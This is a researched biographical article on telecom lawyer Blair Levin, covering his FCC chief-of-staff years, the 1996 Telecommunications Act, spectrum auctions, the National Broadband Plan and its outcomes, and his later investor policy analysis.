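# Blair Levin: A Career in Telecommunications and Technology Policy

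## Who is Blair Levin, and what did he do at the FCC in the 1990s?

Blair Levin is an American lawyer who has worked for more than thirty years on the rules for telephone, cable, wireless and internet companies. From 1993 to 1997 he was chief of staff to Reed Hundt, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the independent US agency that regulates the radio spectrum and telephone, broadcast, cable and satellite services. He returned to the agency in 2009–2010 to direct the National Broadband Plan, its plan for extending high-speed internet. In most of the years since 2001 he has forecast government decisions for investors.

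| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 1984–1993 | Partner, Parker, Poe, Adams and Bernstein (North Carolina law firm) |
| December 1993 – October 1997 | Chief of staff to the FCC chairman |
| 1998–2000 | President, Blue Hill Consulting |
| January 2001 – 2005 | Policy analyst for investors, Legg Mason |
| 2005–2008 | Policy analyst for investors, Stifel Nicolaus |
| 2008–2009 | Co-lead, technology group of the Obama transition team |
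| 2009 – May 2010 | Executive director, National Broadband Plan, FCC |
| 2010–2014 | Fellow, Aspen Institute |
| From 2010 | Executive director, Gig.U (a university broadband project) |
| From October 2014 (now ended) | Nonresident senior fellow, Brookings Institution |
| November 2014 – autumn 2026 | Adviser, then policy analyst, New Street Research |
| From October 2026 | Senior fellow, Center on Technology Policy, New York University |

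Most of the years come from a CV of about 2015, Brookings' *Blair Levin*, and the months come from other sources. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Telecom Symposium*, a speaker's biography, gives the exact span of his first FCC job, which was a little short of the "four years" he describes. Clark (2009), in *First Pitch*, reported in early June 2009 that the FCC was bringing him back, and the Aspen Institute's *Blair Levin, Telecommunications Policy Strategist* (2010) gave 7 May 2010 as his departure date. Brookings (2014) and New Street Research (2014), an equity research firm, announced his arrival within six weeks of each other. Neenan (2026), in *Levin Joins NYU Center on Technology Policy*, reported his newest post on 13 October, a month after Levin said he was leaving New Street.

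The short biographies on think tank websites are less reliable. *Blair Levin*, a page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, where he has also been a nonresident senior associate, still lists him at both Brookings and New Street. Brookings's current page refers to his fellowship in the past tense, with no end date, but still lists him at New Street.

Levin studied at Yale College and Yale Law School and worked at Parker, Poe before taking any government post listed on his CV. According to his U.S. Department of Justice biography, his clients there were new communications ventures and local governments that needed advice on public financing. He had therefore already represented the sort of company that needs something from established telephone or cable operators when he joined the FCC, which regulates those operators.

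### The FCC and the chief of staff's job

The FCC has five commissioners, including a chairman, and needs three votes to act. It makes law through rulemaking, in which it proposes a rule, takes public comments, and adopts a final version with written reasons. Opponents can then challenge the rule in court. A chief of staff has no vote. The government's 1996 directory of senior posts, GPO (1996), lists Levin in the chairman's office with a senior adviser and two attorney advisers, one of whom, Julius Genachowski, later became FCC chairman.

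Levin's daily work is only partly documented. He met with lobbyists, and in *Telecom Then, AI Now*, a podcast from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for local broadband, he recalls one who asked for a level playing field on which the lobbyist's own team could run downhill. He also attended conferences of conservative think tanks that opposed Hundt's programme and told Hundt which objections he could not answer. In *Hundt Looks Back at His Personal 1984*, a passage from Hundt's memoir published by Next TV, the chairman regrets telling reporters that cable companies should be "grateful" for a cut in their rates, and asks Levin at the 8:30 staff meeting to write a correction letter.

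A trade magazine called Levin "The Sixth Commissioner", a line his official biographies repeat. Much of the work was getting three votes. Hundt writes in his chapter of a 2026 American Enterprise Institute volume, Jamison's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, that only two of the five commissioners were Clinton supporters, and that judges used written disagreements between commissioners as a reason to overturn rules. He says that nearly every vote was unanimous for four years. Press reports at the time described more friction. The Los Angeles Times' *Telecom Upheaval*, on Hundt's resignation in 1997, described open hostility between him and Commissioner James Quello. But Hundt said that day that he and Quello had disagreed on 12 of some 1,500 decisions, under one per cent. The two accounts are compatible, because the men disliked each other but mostly voted together. Hundt's explanation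 is that commissioners would oppose a chairman for political reasons but hesitated to oppose the expert staff.

### The bargain of the 1996 Act

The largest job of those years was implementing the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Act grew out of the break-up of AT&T, the old national telephone monopoly. From 1984, seven regional companies, the Baby Bells, held the local monopolies, while AT&T kept its long-distance business and competed with MCI and Sprint. A court decree barred the Bells from offering long distance, making equipment or providing information services, and a federal judge, Harold Greene, ruled on every exception. The Bells wanted these restrictions lifted. A bill nearly passed in 1994, and the Republicans rewrote it after they took Congress. The new version passed with 91 votes in the Senate and 414 in the House, and President Clinton signed it on 8 February 1996.

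The deal at its centre ran in this order:

1. Each local phone company lost its exclusive franchise. A rival could now connect to its network, lease parts of it, or buy its services and resell them.
2. The FCC wrote the ground rules for that access. Levin says in a16z's *Beyond Preemption*, a conversation that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published, that people feared the states would side with the Bells, which employed many of their residents and had influence with state utility regulators.
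3. A Bell that wanted to sell long distance had to satisfy a 14-point checklist showing that it had opened its local network. All fourteen points, Levin says, were controversial.
4. After that the Bell could enter long distance.

The Act also let the local companies into video, but by lifting the old restrictions on them. The checklist guarded long distance.

The sequence mattered because a local phone company collects an access charge from any other company whose calls it connects. Mark Jamison, the academic who edited the 2026 volume, puts these charges at roughly 45 per cent of the long-distance companies' costs, with a mark-up of several hundred per cent over what connecting a call cost the Bells. The long-distance companies were therefore already paying almost half their costs to a future competitor. In Hundt's account, holding the Bells back gave the long-distance companies time to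 enter the local market first.

Congress did not write the Act clearly. Levin likes to quote a senator who told Hundt that they had put in everything one side wanted and then everything the other side wanted. In 1999 Justice Antonin Scalia called the Act "a model of ambiguity". The FCC had to decide what the unclear parts meant, and Levin is candid that he and Hundt favored the new entrants, which then included AT&T and MCI. He told a16z that the FCC "bent over backwards" for them because it was bound to err in one direction or the other, and he thought erring towards the Bells would be worse. The Bells would keep their local monopolies, add long distance, and dominate everything, and years of work in Congress would have produced no competition.

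He adds that the courts usually upheld them. Hundt goes further and calls the 1999 decision, *AT&T v. Iowa Utilities Board*, a vindication, which is a bit generous. The Court upheld the FCC's authority but sent back the list of network parts that the Bells had to lease, and the agency had to write a new one.

Levin often says the Act required 110 rulemakings, and cites this as proof that nobody should call it deregulation. The figure is probably the total number of agency actions the Act required, not the number of rulemakings. Hundt counts "more than 100" rulemakings *and other agency actions*. He also recalls Ruth Milkman, a senior FCC adviser, announcing in February 1996 that the agency would decide "all four dozen rulemakings" within 18 months. A total of about 110 required actions, including about 48 rulemakings, would fit all three figures. Levin's point still holds, since four dozen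 rulemakings is a lot for a law that both parties were describing as deregulatory. By Hundt's account, the FCC finished by May 1997, two or three years sooner than the industry expected, partly because it had asked Congress to write the deadlines into the law.

### What access charges did to prices

Levin thinks that history has overlooked the two decisions that may have mattered most, and both concern access charges.

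In the early 1990s few people had a mobile phone, so mobile calls almost always went to wired phones. Levin recalls that 98 per cent of voice calls ended on a wired phone. The wireless company had to pay the local phone company to complete the call, at a rate Levin puts at about 15 cents a minute. The FCC told the local companies that they could charge only what the extra call cost them, which Levin says was really zero. Hundt remembers the new rate as about a tenth of a cent.

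If a customer makes 500 minutes of calls in a month, 490 of them to wired phones, the wireless company owes the local phone company $73.50 at 15 cents a minute, but only 49 cents at a tenth of a cent a minute. No wireless company could sell 500 minutes cheaply at the higher rate. At the lower rate, AT&T's wireless business launched its One Rate plan, which offered a block of 500 minutes at a much lower price, and mobile phones spread beyond doctors and travelling tradesmen. Levin had earlier run up $1,200 a month on his own wireless phone as a lawyer driving around North Carolina, and his firm thought it worth the money.

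The dollar figures are round numbers from memory, and Levin's account that the plan followed "immediately" from the ruling gives the ruling too much credit. Several new wireless companies were entering the market in the same years, which would also have pushed prices down. But competition among wireless companies could not have pushed the retail price below what they all owed the Bells.

A dial-up customer's computer called an internet provider over an ordinary local phone line and stayed connected for an hour or more. If access charges had applied, the provider would have owed the local phone company for every minute. At a hypothetical one cent a minute, an hour a day would have come to $18 a month, nearly all of the $19.95 a month that America Online (AOL) began charging for unlimited access in December 1996. Providers would have had to charge by the minute, as the phone companies did.

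The FCC said that internet providers did not have to pay. The Bells even ended up paying the phone companies that served those providers. When two phone companies exchange calls, the one that sends more pays the other, and the companies serving internet providers received calls all day and sent none. The Bells had themselves set the rate high, though they soon lowered it.

Hundt and Levin describe the politics of this decision differently. Hundt says the Bells did not lobby against it because they wanted the FCC's permission to enter long distance and did not want to annoy the agency. Levin tells a16z that the Bells did press members of Congress to make the FCC allow the charge, and that the chairman's office "might've had something to do with" a letter-writing campaign by Steve Case, who ran AOL, that brought in some 400,000 emails. Levin's version is more believable, if only because it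 is unflattering to him, since it has a regulator's staff quietly encouraging a company to lobby Congress in support of the regulator. The policy also built on earlier FCC decisions. Jamison points out that the FCC had spent decades, from the 1960s on, separating regulated telephone service from unregulated data services, and that the World Wide Web grew up on the unregulated side by accident.

### Spectrum auctions and digital television

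Until the mid-1990s, each city had only two wireless companies, and with no more than that, the low charge for completing calls would have done little for competition. The FCC had often chosen licence holders through comparative hearings, where lawyers argued over which applicant deserved a licence. Levin says favoured interests won and then resold the licences, so the companies that actually built networks started five to ten years late.

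In August 1993 Congress authorised auctions in a budget act that passed the Senate on Vice President Al Gore's tie-breaking vote. The FCC held its first auctions in July 1994 and more small ones up to November. Auction 4, the sale that created the digital mobile industry, ran from 5 December 1994 to 13 March 1995. Eighteen bidders bought 99 licences for $7 billion. Earlier sales brought the total to $7.7 billion, and Hundt's office printed a six-foot cardboard cheque for that amount to present to Clinton and Gore.

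Congress wanted the spectrum auctions to raise money, but Hundt and Levin cared more about who won. To keep the Bells from using their cash and existing mobile customers to buy everything, the FCC capped the amount of spectrum one company could hold in any market. Levin recalls asking Michael Porter, the Harvard expert on competition, how many companies to aim for. Porter told him that the number would fall over time and that he should start with one more than the most he thought the market could support. Levin says the plan was for seven national carriers. Hundt's account, which is probably more exact, is that they aimed for five to seven winners in each local market, with national companies emerging later through mergers. Hundt also wanted to move quickly because he thought a new company could sign up someone without a mobile phone far more easily than it could take a customer from a rival,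 so every month of delay helped the two incumbents.

Progressive friends still tell Levin that auctions simply hand spectrum to the rich. He answers that it depends on the auction's design, and the early results of the 1994 auction support him. But competition has since weakened, and the country is down to three national carriers, which Levin considers one too few. He also gives some credit for competition to the rule that lets customers keep their phone number when they change carriers. Tom Wheeler, then the wireless industry's chief lobbyist, fought that rule as unworkable. Wheeler later became FCC chairman and told Levin it was the lobbying he felt worst about.

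Levin's biographies say that he oversaw the development of digital television standards. In November 1996 he gave a speech on the subject, titled *DTV: Bridge to the Future or Bridge over the River Kwai?*, to Citizens for a Sound Economy, a free-market advocacy group. He evidently spoke publicly for the policy, but the record of his role is thin, and it is not clear how much of the policy he shaped.

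### Whose work was it?

The same doubt applies to the rest, because "oversaw" can describe a large role or a very small one. Congress wrote the 1996 Act, the 1993 auction law and the 1992 Cable Act. Gore set the broad strategy in a working group that included Hundt and began meeting in 1993, before Hundt's confirmation. The commissioners cast the votes. Hundt usually credits specific work to someone other than Levin. The economist Greg Rosston led the thinking on the auctions, with outside game theorists such as Paul Milgrom. (Hundt also credits a different Levin, then young, who later became president of Stanford.) Peter Cowhey, a professor from San Diego, devised the plan that led to a 69-country trade agreement on telecommunications. Judy Harris and Karen Kornbluh worked out with Representative Edward Markey's staff how to pay for the E-Rate, the subsidy that connected schools and libraries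 to the internet.

The chapter calls Levin "the ringleader" of the whole group. That fits his role as chief of staff, in which he kept four dozen rulemakings moving and decided which arguments reached the chairman, while other people did the designing. Hundt thanks Levin for comments on the chapter, so the two men's accounts are not independent. Levin mostly says "we" when he describes his own part. The exceptions, such as the think-tank meetings, are small and specific, which makes them easier to trust. In an article from soon after Hundt's departure, *Mama, don't let your babies grow up to be regulators*, Levin describes an agency "constantly under attack and on the attack", with a Republican Congress trying to dismantle it, so he must have spent some of his time keeping the agency open.

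### Did managed competition work?

Jamison thinks the FCC's central effort under the Act was among the law's least successful results. The Bells served nearly the whole local market, and the law required them to lease their networks to rivals at prices that threatened their finances. They fought back, which Jamison says led to years of litigation. New companies could wait a long time for revenue after spending their investors' money, and many failed. Those that did get started rented the incumbent's wires, so they could offer little that was different. Adam Thierer, an analyst who worked on the bill at the Heritage Foundation and now criticises it, counts 1,575 pages and 6,770 footnotes in three of the FCC's main orders on network sharing between 1996 and 2003. (Hundt and Levin had left before the second and third, but those orders revised rules that began under them.) Jamison thinks the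 real gains came where the law removed barriers and then left companies alone, and his best example is mobile service.

Hundt and Levin concede much of this. Hundt accepts that the exchange of markets never took place. AT&T was the only long-distance company to make a serious attempt at local service, and in the summer of 1997 it gave up and proposed to merge with one of the Bells. Hundt called the merger "unthinkable", and AT&T dropped it. The FCC's economist Michael Katz had devised a formula for the leasing prices, "total element long-run incremental cost", meant to estimate what each piece of a network adds to a company's costs over the long run. Levin tells the Institute for Local Self-Reliance that he is not sure they got the prices "entirely right". He thinks the arrangement might have succeeded, and he notes that Congress had asked for it. But when a later chairman, Michael Powell,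 ended it around 2004, the long-distance companies sold themselves to the Bells and that kind of competition ended.

Hundt's more general defence is that investment rose sharply once the industry had clear rules. It did, but this is poor evidence for the rules, because the market peaked in March 2000 and then fell, and Hundt himself lists the overinvestment of the late 1990s among his unhappy surprises.

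Levin has the better reply, and it concerns Jamison's favourite example, wireless. Wireless companies were free to set their own retail prices, but they could set low ones only because the FCC had forced down the price that the Bells charged them. "We didn't regulate it, but we regulated on behalf of it," Levin says of the internet, and the same is true of wireless. Jamison does not address this point. However, it does not justify the leasing rules, because capping one fee at one bottleneck is a much smaller task than pricing every component of a telephone network. A person could consistently think the first was wise and the second a mistake, and Levin's own view is close to that.

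Levin also admits that some of the best results were luck. The 1992 Cable Act had required cable companies to sell the channels they owned to satellite broadcasters on equal terms, which the largest of them, John Malone's TCI, had refused to do. The FCC put these program access rules into effect, and satellite television grew, as intended, but nobody had planned for the cable industry's reaction. Levin told a16z that Malone and the rest of the industry saw that satellite had lower costs and lighter regulation, concluded that it would beat them within ten years, and went looking for another business. They found broadband, which gave the phone companies the wired competitor that the 1996 Act was meant to create by other means. Levin calls this one of the "great accidents of policy". Hundt remembers it a little differently. He says the FCC's cable rules pushed the companies to build capacity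 for more channels, which they later used to carry internet traffic. In both accounts, Jamison is right that the planners did not see it coming, but a regulation set it off.

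## How did he direct the National Broadband Plan, and how has it fared?

After the 2008 election, Levin and Julius Genachowski, his colleague from Hundt's office, jointly led the Obama transition team's group on technology, innovation and government reform, according to the Aspen Institute. Genachowski had not yet arrived as FCC chairman in June 2009, so the acting chairman, Michael Copps, hired Levin to run the National Broadband Plan. Eggerton reported in *FCC Taps Levin To Coordinate Development of National Broadband Plan* that Copps thought the plan was probably the most important undertaking in the commission's history.

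Levin described the job offer in 2015, five years after the plan appeared, at the Brookings Institution event *Bringing Internet Access to Every American*. Copps then asked what he would do about Title II, the part of the law that lets the FCC regulate a company as it regulated telephone monopolies. Levin said that he would do nothing, and that Genachowski would deal with it before the plan came out and nobody would have to worry about it again. He now tells the story as a joke against himself.

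Congress had ordered the plan in the Recovery Act, the stimulus law of 17 February 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Broadband Plan* lists what the law required: a way to give everyone access to broadband, a strategy for making it affordable and widely used, a review of how far networks had spread, and a plan for using them in health care, education, energy, public safety and many other areas. The law gave the FCC a year to write the plan, but no specific power to carry it out or to change the universal service law.

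The plan was therefore advisory. About half of its 208 recommendations were for the FCC, which still had to put each one through an ordinary rulemaking. The rest were for Congress, other agencies, states and private groups. The commissioners voted on a short mission statement but never on the plan. Three weeks after the plan came out, a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had no authority to stop Comcast from interfering with file-sharing traffic. The question Levin had left to Genachowski now put all of the agency's broadband goals in doubt.

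### How the team worked

The FCC called the project the Omnibus Broadband Initiative. Levin told Fierce Network, in *‘America used to build the future’*, that 250 people worked on it. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Looking Back on Ten Years of the National Broadband Plan* (2020), he said he had hired "a really perfect team of 70 people". The 70 were probably the core staff, and the 250 everyone who contributed. Many came from consulting firms and Wall Street. Levin says that Erik Garr, who was effectively his deputy but didn't have the title, wrote more of the plan than he did, because Garr sat in the writers' room for the last three weeks.

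Levin planned the work as a three-act play. The team would present the facts about broadband at the FCC's September meeting, then the options, then the recommendations. In August it held about 20 workshops, which kept many lobbyists in Washington through their holidays. By the end there had been 36 workshops and nine hearings around the country. The FCC's *Preface* to the plan reports some 23,000 comments from more than 700 parties, totaling about 74,000 pages. Harold Feld, a public interest advocate known for his energy, wrote a blog post begging the FCC to stop.

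Levin says the open workshops replaced the private meetings in which companies usually lobby the agency. They cannot have replaced all of them, because the FCC also received about 1,100 filings of the kind that record such contacts. But he makes a good point that with 25 issues open at once, no company could oppose the whole plan without endangering proposals it liked. The cable companies liked the team's proposals for getting people online but hated its ideas about set-top boxes, while AT&T liked the spectrum proposals but disliked those on the rates for business lines.

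The FCC delivered the plan on 16 March 2010, a month late. Levin left seven weeks later.

### Six goals and a new use for telephone subsidies

The FCC's *Goals for a High-Performance America*, the plan's second chapter, set six goals for 2020. Speeds are in megabits per second (Mbps), and a gigabit is 1,000 megabits.

| Goal | Target for 2020 | Position around 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fast home service | 100 million homes with affordable access to 100 Mbps download and 50 Mbps upload (50 and 20 by 2015) | Average download speed of about 4 Mbps |
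| 2. Mobile leadership | The world's fastest and most extensive wireless networks; 500 megahertz more spectrum for broadband (300 by 2015) | 50 megahertz available to assign |
| 3. Service for everyone | Affordable broadband, and the skills to use it; adoption above 90 per cent | 14 million people without access; about two-thirds of adults with broadband at home |
| 4. Community institutions | Affordable 1-gigabit service for schools, hospitals and government buildings in every community | 97 per cent of schools online, many of them slowly |
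| 5. Public safety | One national wireless network for all emergency services | Services from different places often unable to communicate |
| 6. Energy | Everyone able to track their energy use in real time | No figure |

The third goal needed the most money. The FCC estimated that reaching the 14 million people without access, in 7 million homes, would cost $24 billion more than the networks would earn, or about $3,400 a home. The plan proposed to get most of that money from existing subsidies. Universal service money had supported telephone lines in places expensive to serve. Over ten years, in three stages, the FCC would move it into a Connect America Fund for broadband, with a separate Mobility Fund for wireless coverage. The FCC would also reform the access charges Levin had fought over in the 1990s and extend Lifeline, the telephone discount for poor households, to broadband.

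The subsidised service only had to reach 4 Mbps. A comparison in the FCC's *National Broadband Plan Chapter 8 Availability* shows that this minimum was higher than most countries had set, though Australia was aiming for 12 Mbps by 2018. A rural home that was expensive to reach could therefore count as served at one twenty-fifth of the plan's target speed for 100 million others.

### Paying broadcasters to give up spectrum

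The plan's best-known proposal, the incentive auction, became law even though the body that recommended it had no power to enact it. The FCC wanted 120 megahertz from the television bands because most households now watched through cable or satellite. TV Technology's *National Broadband Plan emphasizes wireless technology, subscription-based business models* lists television spectrum at 11 to 15 cents per megahertz for each person covered. Wireless companies had paid $1.28 at auction for neighboring frequencies, roughly nine to twelve times as much.

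Austin Schlick, then the FCC's general counsel, recalled at the Brookings event how the team arrived at the mechanism. Levin asked whether stations had a legal right to payment if they gave up their channels, and Schlick said no. Levin then asked whether wireless companies could pay the stations. They probably could not, because money earned from a federal asset has to go to the Treasury. Only Congress could let the stations keep a share.

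The plan therefore asked Congress for that power. The White House backed the idea in June 2010, and Congress passed the Spectrum Act in February 2012. The auction then had to find out how much spectrum the stations would sell, and at what price, when nobody knew either beforehand. It worked like this:

1. The FCC offered each station a high price for its channel and lowered the offer round by round. A station could accept the lower price or drop out and keep broadcasting. It could also take a smaller sum to move to the less desirable VHF channels.
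2. Software checked whether the stations that had dropped out would still fit into a smaller television band without interfering with one another. Once there was no room left for a station, its price stopped falling.
3. Wireless companies bid against each other for the spectrum that this would clear.
4. If their bids did not cover the payments to stations and the cost of moving the others, the FCC reduced the amount it was trying to clear and repeated the process.

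The auction opened in March 2016 and closed on 13 April 2017. Gary Epstein, who ran it for the FCC, gave the results in *Remarks of Gary M Epstein* (2017). The auction cleared 84 megahertz, of which 70 went to licensed wireless service, and raised $19.8 billion. More than $10 billion of that went to 175 stations, 36 of which received over $100 million each. Another $1.75 billion was set aside for moving costs, and more than $7 billion went to reducing the federal deficit. T-Mobile spent the most, nearly $8 billion, and Levin says it later used the spectrum for 5G.

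The incentive auction delivered 70 per cent of the spectrum the plan had called for, two years late. It was also slow by the plan's own standards. According to the Brookings Institution's *FCC incentive auction marks progress and pitfalls towards freeing wireless spectrum*, the planners had complained that reallocating spectrum took six to thirteen years. The auction took seven to close, and the last stations had until the middle of 2020 to move. Levin still calls it probably the plan's most important initiative, and that seems right. He tells people disappointed by the money it raised that an earlier auction had already taken a great deal of the wireless companies' cash.

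An FCC web page credits the plan with introducing the idea. Epstein traces it to a 2002 paper by Evan Kwerel, an FCC economist, and Levin agrees that the proposal "was lying around and no one was taking it seriously". His team added political attention and a request to Congress.

Broadcasters doubted from the start that the auction was voluntary. TV Technology reported in *FCC broadband plan calls for recouping of 120MHz of TV spectrum* that the plan had a fallback if too few stations volunteered, which included requiring more of them to share channels. The FCC staff replied in a technical paper, *Spectrum Analysis*, that two stations could share one channel, both broadcast in high definition, and keep most or all of their revenue. The results support the staff, since 133 of the 145 stations that sold their channels outright said they intended to share another station's.

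But the broadcasters were right about the stations that did not sell. Although selling was voluntary, the FCC required 957 stations that had sold nothing to move to new channels. Eggerton (2017) reported that broadcasters compared the move to a second digital transition. The reimbursement fund addresses part of their complaint, but not the disruption.

### What the country had by 2020

The other results are harder to assess, partly because the FCC decided not to track them. The plan had recommended a public dashboard to track its goals. Levin says he asked the chairman for a regular review, and the chairman agreed, but his public relations adviser vetoed it because it would invite criticism. The Benton Foundation, a non-profit, tracked the recommendations instead. Schlick thought its scores were generous and rewarded effort, and pointed out that they gave a new website the same weight as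 500 megahertz of spectrum.

Levin recalled in March 2020 that the average home download speed had risen from 4.1 Mbps to about 96 Mbps. That is a huge improvement, but the figure does not show how many homes could afford 100 Mbps or how fast uploads were. Comcast (2021) lists its low-cost service at 25 Mbps down and 3 up in 2020, and 50 down and 5 up a year later. Even the later upload speed was a quarter of the plan's 2015 milestone. Comcast sold faster service at higher prices, but the plan's goal included affordability.

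The plan missed its target of more than 90 per cent broadband adoption. According to Comcast's report, about 75 per cent of households had a home broadband subscription in 2021, and only half did in cities with high poverty rates. (The 2010 baseline counted adults rather than households, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.) In a 2015 article that Speed Matters quoted in *Five years into the National Broadband Plan*, Levin had already called adoption the plan's greatest shortfall and complained that some in government thought acts of charity could address it. The remedy is less obvious than his complaint suggests. In the federal survey that Comcast cites, 60 per cent of people without home internet said they did not need it or were not interested, and only 19 per cent blamed the monthly cost. Levin himself says that experts still disagree about how much of the problem is due to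 price, relevance or skill.

Levin and Schlick both consider spectrum the most successful part. The supply grew well beyond the 50 megahertz of 2010 through the incentive auction, other auctions, and sharing. For example, the Navy had claimed one band nationwide for its aircraft carriers, and the government opened it to others where the ships were not present. In 2015, the *5th Interim Progress Report on Ten Year Timetable* from NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that manages federal spectrum, listed between 152 and 254 megahertz of non-federal bands. Most of the uncertainty was about television. Replacing the television estimate with the incentive auction's 84 megahertz brings the total to 194, so reaching 500 depended heavily on federal bands and on whether shared bands count.

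The universal service fund moved from telephones to broadband, a shift Levin calls almost seamless, though he is not sure the plan treated rural phone companies correctly. The FCC was slower to reform Lifeline and had only returned to it in 2015. The 2012 Spectrum Act also created FirstNet, the national network for emergency services, which AT&T built. One of the plan's staff went to the White House and started the Green Button, which lets customers download data about their energy use but falls well short of real-time tracking for everyone.

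In 2026, Levin called the plan "a mixed bag". He attributes its failures mostly to institutional problems. He would now put such a project in the White House or the Commerce Department, because an independent agency could not make other departments follow it. He also hired outsiders who then left, and says about a third of the staff should have stayed to carry out the work. As evidence, he cites the spectrum chapter, whose main authors, Ruth Milkman and John Leibovitz, ran the FCC's wireless bureau and remained there. Schlick adds that the plan still saved time. The FCC normally spent 18 months deciding whether something was a good idea and another 18 doing it, but for two years it could skip the first step by working down a checklist.

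One of Levin's biggest regrets about the plan is that "we didn't talk about the potential negative impact on children". This is a little too harsh, because the Congressional Research Service lists child online safety among the subjects the plan covered. But the plan did not consider that the services themselves might be harmful. Levin said in 2020 that his team had treated broadband and the big data platforms as "100% good", and that a new plan would need to specify where to constrain them.

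### The argument over shared networks

Other critics thought the plan was too easy on the cable and phone companies. They wanted open access, in which the owner of a network lets other providers sell service over it, much as the 1996 Act had tried to do with telephone lines. A month before the plan came out, the Open Internet Coalition argued for this model in a statement printed in Next TV's *Google to Build Its Own Killer App Network*. The plan's chapter on goals offers only a review of wholesale access policies.

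Levin replies that two wires, cable and telephone, already passed about 90 per cent of American homes, which he thinks was true nowhere else except perhaps Canada. He argues that competition between networks could therefore do what sharing did abroad. But his own team found that this competition had stalled. Investors had told Verizon that its fibre network, FiOS, would not pay off, so AT&T saw no reason to build one, and the cable companies saw no reason to improve their networks. For the first time since the commercial internet began, no national provider was planning a better network than the best existing one. Levin admits that his team "couldn't figure out a good regulatory path" out of this. Perhaps the fate of the leasing rules in the 1990s had made sharing hard to propose again, but the plan offered no alternative to the critics' remedy.

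### Did the plan lead to Google Fiber and Internet Essentials?

Levin told Fierce Network that some of the plan's most important outcomes were not in the plan itself. He cited Google's fibre network, which forced the established companies to invest, and Comcast's cheap service for poor families.

Google announced its network on 10 February 2010, nearly five weeks before the FCC published the plan. The published plan therefore cannot have prompted the network, but the process of developing it could have, and there is good evidence for this from the time. Google explained in *Experimenting with new ways to make broadband better, faster, and more available* (2010) that it had recently advised the FCC to build very fast test networks and wanted to act on its own advice. Schlick, who had moved to Google by 2015, says that when staff were briefing Sergey Brin, one of the founders, on what Google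 would recommend to the FCC, Brin asked why they didn't build it themselves.

How much it changed is less certain. Google planned to reach between 50,000 and 500,000 people, so nearly all of the national effect had to come from competitors. Schlick says that whenever Google announced a city, the local phone company announced gigabit service there too, and that prices were different in cities where Google was absent. He was a Google employee, but a price difference is the right sort of evidence. However, Free Press, in *Google’s Announcement of High-Speed Broadband Experiment Should Inspire FCC to Think Big* (2010), pointed out that Verizon had already built fibre capable of comparable speeds. Levin has become more confident over time, but his earlier account is better. In 2020 he said that Google Fiber "was not a business success", that the upgrades would have come eventually, and that he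 didn't know whether they would have come as fast without the plan. By 2026 he was saying, "We caused a defection and that changed everything."

The Comcast claim is weaker. Levin says that David Cohen, a senior Comcast executive, heard a talk by John Horrigan, who worked on adoption for the plan, decided that Comcast ought to do something, and created Internet Essentials. But Techdirt's *Comcast Lobbyist Admits To Holding Internet Service For The Poor Hostage* (2012) quotes a different account that Cohen gave the *Washington Post*. He said Comcast was ready to launch such a service in autumn 2009, but he told the staff to wait because the company was about to bid for NBC Universal and he wanted something to offer the FCC.

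The later dates fit Cohen's account. Comcast made the $9.95-a-month offer on 22 December 2010, the day before the FCC announced it was moving to approve the merger, according to Next TV's *Comcast to Offer $9.95 Broadband to Low-Income Households*. Fernandez (2011) reported in *Comcast to launch discounted Internet for low-income families* that the service was launching nationally in August 2011. Genachowski also said the service came out of the merger review. Both stories could be true, since Levin's team was already holding workshops in the summer of 2009 and Cohen may have picked up the idea there. But in that case, the plan inspired a service that Comcast withheld from poor families for nearly two years, and the merger turned it into a commitment.

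The service did get people online. *Increasing low-income broadband adoption through private incentives* compared eligible households in Comcast's territory with similar households served by other cable companies, and found that adoption rose more in Comcast's territory between 2011 and 2015. Levin's figure of 8 million people "who otherwise wouldn't be online" is too high, though, because Comcast says only that more than 80 per cent of its sign-ups had no connection before, and some of those would have bought one anyway.

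## What has he done outside government?

Since his first FCC job, Levin has spent about twenty years telling investors what the government was likely to do. From 2001 to 2008 he worked at Legg Mason and its successor, Stifel Nicolaus. The U.S. Department of Justice biography describes him as the principal analyst of telecom, media and technology regulation there. He returned to this work at New Street Research from 2014 until August 2026.

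### What a policy analyst sells

Levin became a policy analyst at New Street Research, which mainly advised institutional investors, such as the managers of large funds. A policy analyst estimates how regulators, courts and Congress will affect companies' earnings, then writes notes to clients and takes their calls. When New Street hired Levin, it listed his subjects as the FCC's open internet rules, merger reviews, spectrum auctions and a possible rewrite of the 1996 Act.

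The simplest case is a merger. Suppose a company's shares would be worth $10 if its merger went through and $5 if a court blocked it. If they trade at $8, investors are treating the merger as 60 per cent likely. An analyst who puts the chance at 45 per cent would value the shares at $7.25 and consider them overpriced. That analyst may have no new information about the company's business, only a better estimate of how one judge will rule. Levin says he never advises on particular stocks, so his clients and the colleagues who cover the companies must judge what the odds mean for the shares.

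In the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *2026 Predictions with Blair Levin* (2026), Levin described how the FCC chairman, Brendan Carr, opened two proceedings in May 2025 that threatened the value of the wireless company Dish's spectrum licences. Levin recalled telling clients that Dish would probably win in court if its chairman, Charlie Ergen, had two or three years to fight. But Ergen had to refinance the company's debts by the middle of 2026, and lenders would not wait to find out what the licences were worth, so Dish had to sell spectrum.

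Anyone who sold Dish shares because of this would have missed a large gain. Levin recalls that the shares rose by 300 or 400 per cent because the forced sale turned out very well for shareholders. AT&T bought spectrum in the sale, which let it sell more home internet over its mobile network and gave it less reason to build fibre. That was bad for the cable companies, which already faced competition from wireless home service, which was cheaper but slower, and from fibre, which was faster.

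Immigration is a less obvious example. Levin says the first thing people buy after crossing the border is a wireless phone, and that New Street found recent immigration had been very good for wireless companies. He expected the US population to be smaller at the start of 2026 than a year earlier, so the companies would be competing in a market that had stopped growing.

Levin thinks investors get more honest analysis than the public does. He calls Wall Street a "reality-based community" with a discipline that political talk shows lack. There is some truth in this, since clients who lose money on a forecast can stop paying for it. But the notes go to clients, so the public record of Levin's forecasts is mostly the ones trade reporters happened to quote. That sample is too small and haphazard to give a success rate.

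### How some forecasts turned out

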